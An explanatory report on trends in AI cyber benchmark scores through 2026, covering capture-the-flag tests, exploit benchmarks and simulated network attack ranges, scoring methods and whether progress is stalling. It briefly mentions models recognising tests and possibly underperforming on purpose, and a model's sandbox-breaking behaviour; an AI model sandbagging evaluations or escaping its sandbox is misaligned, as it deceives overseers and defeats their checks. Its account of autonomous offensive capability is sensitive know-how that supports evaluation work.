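# Have AI cyber benchmark scores kept rising, and is AI progress hitting a wall?

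## What do cyber benchmarks measure, and what would count as a wall?

AI cyber benchmarks are standard tests of how well AI models find weaknesses in computer systems and turn them into working attacks. Governments, AI companies and independent laboratories use them to judge how much harm a new model could do if misused, and how much it could help people defend networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run such tests since November 2023. At that time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time at tasks suited to someone with less than a year of experience.

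Cyber benchmark scores have kept rising through 2026. The newest result, dated 1 December, is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two OpenAI models in the title broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If "AI is hitting a wall" means that test results have stopped improving, the claim is wrong, at least about hacking. Others use the phrase to talk about how companies train models, what high scores are worth outside the laboratory, or how far the present kind of model can ever go. Cyber scores are indirect evidence at best on those questions.

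### From quiz questions to whole networks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so evaluators can compare this month's model with one from two years ago, provided they ran both the same way.

The simplest cyber tests are multiple-choice quizzes. *CyberMetric* (2024) offers sets of up to 10,000 questions, and on the 80-question set the best models at the time were already more accurate than the 30 people who took it without reference material. But a model can know a lot about security without being able to break into a system. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), frontier models (the most capable available at the time) did well on knowledge and beginners' puzzles, but much worse when they had to combine several steps in a realistic setting. Evaluators now tend to use quizzes as a first step. For example, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding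 Loss of Control* (2026) starts with multiple-choice items, then uses hacking puzzles, and ends with tasks where the model must produce an attack that verifiably works.

The puzzles are capture-the-flag tasks, or CTFs, a format from hacking competitions in which the player exploits a flaw in a system to recover a hidden string of text, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 of them from four professional-level competitions. Each task has a description, some starter files and a checking program, which awards 1 for the right flag and 0 for anything else. For human comparison, the paper uses the time the first team in the competition took to solve each task, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024 no model working without hints solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. Because the models could not solve so many of the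 tasks, *Cybench* also splits each one into smaller questions, so that a model can get partial credit for finding a flaw it cannot yet exploit.

CTFs are designed to have a solution, while other tests use flaws in real software. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes vulnerability discovery, which means finding a weakness, from exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. It gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that most of them measure exploit development. One of these, CyberGym, gives the model descriptions of 1,507 historical flaws and requires it to crash the affected program. A crash counts only if the repaired version of the program does not crash on the same input. Another, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in a browser component and awards up to 16 points for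 each, depending on how much control the model gains. Only one of the fifteen or so benchmarks explicitly tests defence, so rising "cyber scores" almost entirely reflect greater measured ability to attack.

Discovery is harder to score because nobody can write an answer key for an unknown flaw. The testing laboratory Irregular gets around this with a suite named FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that the model gets a security objective on current off-the-shelf software or hardware, and the testers can check whether it succeeded. They don't plant a flaw or prepare a route to the objective.

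Cyber ranges, the largest tests, are simulated computer networks in which the model must carry an attack through many connected steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one, The Last Ones, with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Evaluators can score a range by the average number of steps completed or by the share of runs that reach the end, and the two scores can differ widely. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 of the 32 steps (69%) in AISI's first tests but finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs.

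### What goes into a score

A model may solve a task on one try and fail it on the next, so evaluators usually run each task several times. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt, usually averaged over repeated runs. Pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 20% chance per try becomes 89% over ten tries.

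In practice nobody knows p, so the usual method, set out in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is to run the task n times, count the c successes, and calculate the chance that k runs picked at random from the n include at least one success. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The choice of k can change the score a lot. OpenAI runs its hardest CTFs 16 times each and reports pass@12. A task that the model solved once in those 16 runs would score 0.75 under pass@12 and about 0.06 under pass@1. The higher score is more relevant to an attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed, and the lower one to an attacker who gets a single try before an alarm goes off.

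Comparing such scores directly can be misleading because the test rules differ. AISI reports its CTF results as pass@1, while *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses pass@10 with fifteen minutes per attempt. Scores can also vary widely on a single benchmark. *CT0* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 27 of 33 Cybench challenges, or 82%, when one success in three long attempts was enough. The strongest comparison model scored 56.1% when Cybench was split into 171 subtasks, with one attempt at each and a small budget. A chart joining the two figures would show a steep drop caused only by the change in rules.

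The budget is normally a cap on the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, that a model may process in one attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count everything the model reads, everything it writes and its intermediate reasoning, and use caps of 50 million tokens for a CTF and 100 million for The Last Ones. If the cap is low, a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens.

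A model only produces text, so to act on a computer it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes its commands to a machine, returns the results and keeps a record of what has happened. In Cybench, this cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches the limit. Better scaffolds raise scores without any change to the model. AISI spent two weeks improving one and gained nearly 10 percentage points on its cyber development tasks. To reach a 25% success rate, its best scaffold needed about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one used.

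Scores reported under the same model name can also come from different versions of the model. Developers save versions, called checkpoints, during training, and evaluators sometimes receive more than one. One checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the cyber range The Last Ones 3 times in 10 and never finished a second range, Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint finished The Last Ones 6 times in 10 and Cooling Tower 3 times in 10. Epoch AI attributes part of the public disagreement over whether Mythos Preview surpassed GPT-5.5 to people looking at the weaker checkpoint's results.

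Scores also depend on safeguards, the refusals and monitoring meant to stop the public from using a model for attacks. AISI switched these off for the Zero Energy tests and used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). These results measure what the model can do, which may be far more than an ordinary user can get out of it. Testing without safeguards is better for following a trend, because a stricter refusal policy could otherwise look like a loss of skill.

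### Four meanings of "hitting a wall"

The simplest meaning of "hitting a wall" is that measured scores have stopped rising. The best score would then stay flat over several releases, on tests that still had room for improvement and with budgets large enough for the models to show what they can do. (A flat line at 98% means only that the test has become too easy.) Rising scores are direct evidence only against this kind of wall. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. On Irregular's evasion tests, however, the same two models scored 52% and 51%. If progress had stopped in general, scores would be this flat across most skills at once.

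Progress can slow without stopping. AISI tracks the length of task, in human expert time, that the best models complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. At the revised rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year. A return to doubling every 8 months would be a marked slowdown, but the length would still nearly triple every year.

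The trend also depends on which models are charted. AISI's trend charts follow the best model so far, so their lines can rise or level off but never fall. An average over all models can fall even while the best ones improve, because companies release small, cheap models alongside large ones. On the HAL *Cybench* leaderboard, compiled by a Princeton University group, nine systems built on models from 2024 and early 2025 scored between 0% and 25%, with an average below 15%. The top score of 25% is the relevant one for claims about what AI can do at all, but not for claims about what most people have available. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months.

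Much of the argument about a wall concerns pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The claim is that each increase in its scale now produces a smaller improvement. Cyber scores might then flatten, but they could also keep rising, because developers can use better data, train models to reason step by step, build better scaffolds, and let models work longer on each task. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power can make up the difference if it gets roughly 25 times as much when it is in use. However, models with more training still score higher when given the same amount of computing power in use. Rising cyber scores are therefore compatible with shrinking returns from pretraining.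 A direct test would have to measure how much each increase in pretraining scale improved the resulting model.

Another version of the claim is that scores are rising but usefulness is not. The cyber charts cannot refute this, because they would look the same if it were true. One reason to take it seriously is that the ranges AISI used in April had no active defenders and did not penalize models for actions that would have set off an alarm. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, also said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that current tests cover only the "bare bones fundamentals". The best evidence would mostly come from what attackers and defenders achieve with the models, though a benchmark comes closer to this when its target is a real product. During the FrontierCyber runs, for example, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited a previously unknown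 flaw in a widely deployed database system.

The strongest claim about a wall is that the current kind of model has a limit it cannot pass, however much computing power developers add. If so, some class of cyber task should stay at zero across model generations and at any budget, while scores on all easier tasks rise towards the maximum. Rising scores can disprove a limit at a particular level, but they cannot rule out a higher one. Some current tasks might belong to such a class. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge in Elite, FrontierCyber's top tier, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. However, results from two models made by one company are weak evidence for a permanent barrier, and earlier zero scores on cyber tests have not lasted. No model could complete an expert-level task in AISI's CTF suite before April 2025, but a year later Mythos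 Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts. The zero score on Cooling Tower lasted only until AISI received the next checkpoint of the same model.

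## Have scores on fixed cyber tests kept rising?

Scores have kept rising on almost every fixed cyber test that evaluators have given to successive frontier models. They rose until they were close to the maximum, and the newest results, from November 2026, are higher still. Irregular's evasion tests come closest to an exception, because GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on them by only one point.

No single test covers the whole period since 2023. When the early tests became too easy, evaluators moved to harder ones, on which scores started low again. The table therefore compares pairs of results from the same test under what appear to be the same rules. The last column gives the growth in the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which is a fairer measure than percentage points when scores are high. The rows cover different lengths of time, so the column does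 not show which scores rose fastest.

| Test and scoring | Earlier result | Later result | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI apprentice tasks, average success | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) | more than 10 |
| AISI expert tasks, average success | GPT-5.4: 52.4% | GPT-5.5: 71.4% (spring 2026) | 2.3 |
| Cybench, 35 of 40 tasks, pass@1 | Claude Opus 4.5: 89% | Claude Mythos Preview: 100% (April 2026) | no finite value |
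| OpenAI's hardest CTFs, pass@12 | 27% (August 2025) | 76% (November 2025) | 8.6 |
| CVE-Bench, 34 of 40 tasks, pass@1 | 40% (August 2025) | 80% (November 2025) | 6 |
| CyScenarioBench, complete runs, pass@1 | Claude Mythos Preview: 29.2% | Claude Mythos 5: 36.7% (June 2026) | 1.4 |
| FrontierCyber, 226 challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol: 15% | GPT-6 Astra: 38% | 3.5 |
| CVE Rediscovery, 1,829 flaws | Claude Opus 5.5: 81.3% | Claude Mythos 5.2: 89.6% (November 2026) | 2 |

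### AISI's graded tasks

AISI sorts its hacking tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. It usually runs each task ten times per model and averages the results. AISI found that the best model averaged just over 10% on apprentice tasks in early 2024, so nearly all of the rise to 50% came after that. Expert tasks typically require more than ten years of experience, and no model completed one until 2025.

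A year later, the expert level had become the most useful one to track. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported AISI's results for spring 2026: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the top two is within the margin of error, and AISI's first write-up gave Mythos Preview 73%, which would put it ahead, so their order matters little. GPT-5.5's 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 is harder to attribute to chance.

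GPT-5.5 also scored 99% on practitioner tasks. Compared with the 50% that the best models scored on easier apprentice tasks in 2025, this would be a very large improvement in well under a year.

Part of that jump probably comes from changes in AISI's tasks or token budgets. Epoch AI treats each level as a separate benchmark, which avoids the problem.

### Cybench's rise to a perfect score

Systems built on models from 2024 and early 2025 reached at most 25% on Princeton's Cybench leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 89%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100%. These figures appear in *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model.)

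Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because of limits in its test infrastructure. The omission cannot explain the rise, because Mythos Preview would still have scored 87.5% on the full set if it had failed the other five. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, mainly because these results and the leaderboard's 25% come from tests with different scaffolds and budgets.

By then, Cybench could no longer separate the best models. Anthropic (2026) described Mythos Preview as "a striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, yet the two models have the same Cybench score. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about reliability, because a model with a 92% chance of solving each task would solve all 35 in a single pass about one time in twenty.

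### OpenAI's results in autumn 2025

OpenAI's models improved on two tests within three months. One was CVE-Bench, a set of web applications with known flaws, where the model succeeds if it achieves any one of eight kinds of compromise, such as reading private files. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI uses 34 of the 40 applications and gives the model neither a description of the flaw nor the source code. The score rose from 40% in August to 80% in November. It would also have risen on the full set, from at most 49% to at least 68%, regardless of the results on the other six applications.

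On the other test, OpenAI's hardest CTFs, the score rose from 27% to 76%. These are pass@12 scores, which count a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If every task were equally hard, the success rate per attempt would have risen from 2.6% to 11.2%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these rates are only illustrative, but they show how a modest gain per attempt can become a gain of 49 points on the chart. OpenAI also rebuilt its CTF set-up between its o3 model and GPT-5, so results from before August 2025 are not directly comparable with later ones.

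### Why a curve flattens near the top

A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are so close to the highest attainable score that it no longer distinguishes between them. Scores then level off even if the models' ability keeps growing at the same pace.

Odds make this easier to see. The odds are 1 at a 50% success rate, 9 at 90%, and 99 at 99%. Going from 50% to 90% adds 40 points and multiplies the odds by 9, while going from 90% to 99% adds only 9 points but multiplies the odds by 11.

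A standard way to model test results is to let the chance of success depend on the gap between the model's ability *a* and the task's difficulty *d*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

The logarithm of the odds is then a − d, so equal gains in ability multiply the odds by equal factors. Suppose each generation of models has nine times the odds of the one before. Starting from 10%, scores would rise to 50%, 90%, 98.8% and 99.9%. The first two generations add 40 points each, the third adds about 9 and the fourth adds 1. Someone who saw only the chart might conclude that progress had stopped, even though ability rose by the same amount each generation.

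The same distortion occurs at the bottom of the scale, where going from 1% to 10% also multiplies the odds by 11 but looks like a small improvement. Steady progress can therefore look like a long period of failure followed by a sudden breakthrough, so a steep rise through the middle of a scale is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

Odds also have a weakness. They depend heavily on a few tasks when scores are near 100%. On a 35-task test, each task is worth almost 3 percentage points, and solving all 35 makes the measured odds infinite.

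### When the ceiling is below 100%

Some tasks are impossible because their designers made a mistake or because the target cannot be attacked in the required way. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw, so it treats 95% as the highest attainable score. Dividing by 95% raises Opus 4.6's score from 74% to 78%. The correction has a larger effect on the odds of success at higher scores. A raw score of 90% becomes 94.7%, which doubles the odds from 9:1 to 18:1.

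Epoch AI suspects that the highest achievable score on CyberGym is even lower, because the instructions don't make it very clear that the model must use only the described flaw. Anthropic reported that frontier models crash the program at least 95% of the time if any flaw counts, so some of the remaining failures may be cases where the model crashed it using a different flaw. Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated.

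The correction is much larger for ExploitGym, a set of 898 real flaws in a browser component, the Linux kernel and other programs. To succeed, a model must use the given flaw to run code of its choice on the target. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws probably allow this, so Epoch AI sets the ceiling at 65%, or about 584 flaws. A model that exploited 292 flaws would score 32.5% before the correction and 50% after it. If raw scores level off around 65%, the cause will be the test's ceiling, so the plateau won't be evidence that AI progress is hitting a wall.

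### The harder tests of 2026

When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it could find no public exploit benchmark hard enough to measure the model. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared soon afterwards. ExploitBench leaves the target's standard security protections on and gives partial credit, while ExploitGym turns them off and scores each attempt as a success or a failure. According to Epoch AI, both are among the tests on which Mythos Preview made its biggest jumps.

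Later releases brought smaller or less even gains. Anthropic described Mythos 5, released in June, as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests, so the newer model may not have improved on some of them. These results are consistent with a summer slowdown after the jump in April, but three models from one company are too few to establish one.

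CyScenarioBench, made by Irregular, has tasks with several connected stages, and a run counts as a success only if the model completes every stage. Epoch AI lists 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, 16.6% for Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that results from different developers are comparable. Opus 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview but scored lower, because Opus is a less capable tier of Anthropic's general-purpose models. The best score rose from 29.2% to 36.7% between April and June.

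The newest published score comes from Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, which measures how many of 1,829 published flaws a model can find again. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. That 8-point gain reduced the number of missed flaws from about 342 to 190. Scores are already so close to the maximum that the test may not be useful for long.

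OpenAI's autumn releases also suggest continued progress. In a system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol its most capable released models for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra's gain on FrontierCyber is stronger evidence because an outside laboratory ran that test.

### Could the choice of tests create the trend?

Developers choose which results to publish, so a company could make progress look steadier by dropping tests on which its new model did badly. Anthropic has changed which tests it reports. In April it reported Cybench and CyberGym for Mythos Preview. By July it was reporting ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CyScenarioBench and two tests based on finding or exploiting flaws in open-source software and the Firefox browser in its system card for Opus 5. In November it highlighted CVE Rediscovery.

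Some of these changes are justified, because a test on which two successive models score 100% can no longer measure improvement. Anthropic has also published unflattering comparisons, such as Opus 5's weakness at exploitation, but the results it selects lean towards attack. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested whether Claude Fable 5 could repair flaws in real code without breaking it. The model produced working code in 59.8% of cases and secure code in only 19.0%. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, which may have affected the result. The score also comes from a company that sells security products. A single result cannot show a trend, but this one does show that high scores on attack tests don't necessarily carry over to repair.

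Results from testers who choose their own tasks are the best check on selective reporting by developers. Two such testers, AISI and Irregular, found large gains between successive OpenAI models, so selective reporting cannot explain the whole rise.

Changes within a test are easier to miss. *It was in the system card*, a blog post about Opus 5, gives July results on nine challenges from Irregular's benchmark, apparently CyScenarioBench: 24.4% for Opus 4.8, 33.7% for Opus 5 and 47.0% for Mythos 5. In June, Opus 4.8 had scored 16.6% and Mythos 5 had scored 36.7%. Their scores rose because the set of challenges, and possibly other settings, had changed, not because the models had improved. On the same nine challenges, Opus 5's score was a little over a third higher than Opus 4.8's, but comparing Opus 4.8's June score with Opus 5's July score would make it look as if performance had doubled.

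Time limits can change a comparison too. Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym with a two-hour budget but fell behind at six hours. Reporting only the two-hour scores would hide most of the difference.

### Could models be remembering the answers?

Many of these tests use public material. Cybench's puzzles come from past competitions, whose participants often post their solutions online. CyberGym, ExploitBench and CVE Rediscovery use flaws that people have already found, many of which have public descriptions or fixes. A newer model may have been trained on more of this material, so its score could rise without any improvement in skill. This problem especially affects CVE Rediscovery, because the whole task is to find something already published.

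Scores have risen both on old public tasks and on tasks with no published answer, which suggests that recall does not explain most of the trend. AISI does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain its results. FrontierCyber uses current products with no planted flaws, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that the model is not told where to look or how to attack. GPT-6 Astra still solved two and a half times as many of these challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's newest cyber range also has no planted route, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

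Recall may still inflate individual scores, and nobody has measured by how much across these tests. The 100% on Cybench is therefore less impressive than 100% on equally hard unseen puzzles.

Developers could also train models specifically for cyber work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws, so its scores would be weak evidence of general AI progress. Opus 5 is better evidence because Anthropic did not train it specifically for cyber tasks and attributes its improvement over Opus 4.8 mainly to general gains in capability.

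Scores could be too low if a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly on it. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. A future plateau in scores could be hard to interpret unless evaluators can rule out deliberate underperformance.

### Which results can be joined?

The increases within AISI's expert tasks, within CyScenarioBench's June results and within FrontierCyber are the most informative, because the rules appear to have stayed the same. OpenAI's two increases in 2025 are also large enough to be convincing despite doubts about missing tasks. Cybench scores have risen over a long period, but the exact size of the rise is uncertain because the early and late results come from different set-ups.

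Putting scores from two different tests on a common scale requires models that have been run on both. Irregular ran GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, which helps show how much harder one is than the other. Epoch AI's combined cyber index relies on many such overlaps. Without them, percentages from different tests are hard to compare. For example, scores of 25% on Cybench in early 2025 and 38% on FrontierCyber in 2026 don't show that progress was slow, because Cybench used competition puzzles with known solutions, while FrontierCyber used real products in which nobody had planted a flaw.

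## Can models now carry out whole network attacks in tests?

Models can now carry out whole network attacks in simulations where nobody is defending the network. In April 2026, a model completed one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network from beginning to end for the first time. By the end of November, two OpenAI models had taken control of a much better protected network in every run they completed. In both tests, the models started with some access to the network, so neither result shows that a model can get in from outside.

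The hacking puzzles that make up many cyber benchmarks test one skill at a time. A model could solve all of them and still lose track during an attack where each step depends on the one before. CAIBench found this kind of weakness in frontier models in 2025. Cyber ranges are a good place to test whether the current kind of model can keep track of a long task.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

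The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. Its designers planted weaknesses along a 32-step route, which ends when the model copies sensitive data out of a protected internal database. McFadyen and colleagues explain that the steps form nine milestones and that a run earns credit for each milestone it reaches, even if the model doesn't finish.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. The best single run at any budget completed 22 steps.

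AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack and 6 hours for the part that the best run completed. That run covered 69% of the steps but only 43% of the estimated work, so step counts on this range overstate how close a model is to finishing. An expert would need an average of about 16 minutes for each of the 22 completed steps and 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten.

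By April, AISI had raised its estimate for the whole attack from 14 hours to about 20, though the attack still had 32 steps. Describing the same range as a 14-hour task for older models and a 20-hour task for newer ones would therefore overstate the improvement. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the revision equals about two and a half months of progress. AISI does not use its ranges to calculate that trend, so the revision does not affect it.

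Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Its first checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 runs, and the later one in 6 of 10. With 100 million tokens per run, the first checkpoint averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, AISI's next best model in April, averaged 16 and never finished. GPT-5.5 also finished it at the end of April. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives GPT-5.5's first result as 2 finishes in 10 runs, but AISI later reported 3 in 10.

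Ten runs are too few to rank these models. If two models were equally good, a gap as large as 6 against 3 would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The change since February is much clearer, because no earlier model had finished even once.

Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. It has only seven steps, but it was harder for models than the first range. The most recent models in AISI's paper averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps and never completed more than three. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way to the control system, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it can attack industrial equipment. The later checkpoint completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

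### Zero Energy

Both of those ranges represent small, weakly defended networks. AISI warned in April that tests without defences would soon be so easy that they wouldn't distinguish between the best models. It then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest is Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate parts for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include a dedicated computer for the most privileged administrative work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on the machines. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security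 architecture. SpecterOps had also designed and built AISI's earlier ranges, according to an AISI testimonial in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

The main difference from The Last Ones is that AISI planted no route for the model to find. The model started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. AISI told the model only its objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part of the network.

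GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

The scores can't separate the two Astra models, but their speed can. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was almost three times as fast and cost 61% less. (Cost is a weaker measure of ability than time, because it also depends on what OpenAI charges.)

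GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI took to build the range. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this compares the time needed to build a test with the time needed to pass it. The relevant comparison is the time skilled human attackers would need. AISI says it cannot put a precise number on how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

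AISI had expected the range to go unsolved for much longer. To solve it, the models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This suggests that the models were doing more than repeating techniques from their training data. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level of the company's risk framework. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target given only a high-level goal.

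### What made Zero Energy easier than a real network

AISI misconfigured the range, giving the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. They still had no login details, but in effect they began like an attacker who already had a foothold inside the network. This makes Zero Energy more like The Last Ones, which also begins after the attacker has gained access. The next version will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

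The mistake is unlikely to explain why the Astra models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Sol presumably had the same head start, since AISI reports no difference in how it set up the range for the three models.

The network's security software worked automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or tried to remove the intruder. A typical GPT-6 Astra run lasted almost two days without anyone interfering. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have escaped detection, which matters a great deal for attacks on defended systems.

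The simulation differed from a typical company's network in other ways. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. Its small size could make an attack harder, because there are fewer ways in, or easier, because there is less to search through.

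AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. But Thesis9 quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the model might improve them.

### Why steady improvement can look like a jump

The success rate on Zero Energy rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, perhaps partly because the published score for each run is only pass or fail.

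Suppose an attack has n steps, the model succeeds at each step with probability p, and the first failure ends the run. The model then finishes the attack with probability pⁿ and completes p(1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p) steps on average. The table applies these formulas to a 32-step attack. The chance of failure at each step halves from one row to the next.

| Chance of failure at each step | Average steps completed | Runs that finish |
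|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 5% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 2.5% | 21.7 | 44% |
| 1.25% | 26.2 | 67% |
| 0.625% | 28.9 | 82% |

The first halving of the failure rate more than doubles the average number of steps completed, but hardly any runs finish. An evaluator who counted only finished attacks in ten runs would probably see zero both before and after. Two more halvings bring the share of finished runs to 44%. A pass-or-fail chart would show a sudden leap, even though the failure rate fell by half each time.

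AISI's results on The Last Ones fit this pattern reasonably well. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, and the formula predicts that about 20% of runs will finish at that average. None of its ten runs finished, which would happen about one time in ten at that rate. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, for which the formula predicts that a little under half of runs will finish, and 3 of its 10 did.

Real attacks don't fit the formula exactly. Models can retry a failed step, which makes a long attack easier than the table suggests. Steps also vary in difficulty, and a single very hard one can stop every run. When a later model gets past that step, the score can go from zero to nearly 100% in one release.

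A hard obstacle of this sort probably contributed to the Zero Energy result. On Irregular's FrontierCyber test, GPT-6 Astra's odds of success were 3.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the odds at every step of a 32-step attack rose by that much, a model that used to finish 19% of its runs would finish 62%, but its chance of completing 11 runs out of 11 would still be less than 1%. The calculation is only illustrative, because Zero Energy doesn't have a fixed list of 32 steps, but it suggests that the newer models got past something that had stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time.

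The obstacle might have been a problem that only the Astra models' experimental research could solve. It might also have been a lack of time or tokens, since AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more of either, or with different prompts.

Scores averaged over several tasks change more smoothly. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular found that the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI also measured a large improvement between these two models, but only its result looks like a sudden change. CyScenarioBench is the better guide to how fast models are improving, while Zero Energy is more useful for judging whether a particular kind of network would withstand an attack by a particular model.

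Scores of zero on a hard range are also poor evidence that progress has stopped. A model might have halved its failure rate on individual steps several times since the previous release and still not have finished a single run. To detect such gains, evaluators need to measure partial progress, which is harder when they haven't planted an attack route and so have no ready-made list of steps to count.

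### Do other laboratories' models show the same rise?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have both finished The Last Ones, so the improvement isn't confined to one company. Open-weight models from other laboratories are a further check. If they reach the same scores some months later, the rise probably isn't due to one developer's training methods or to special treatment of its models during testing.

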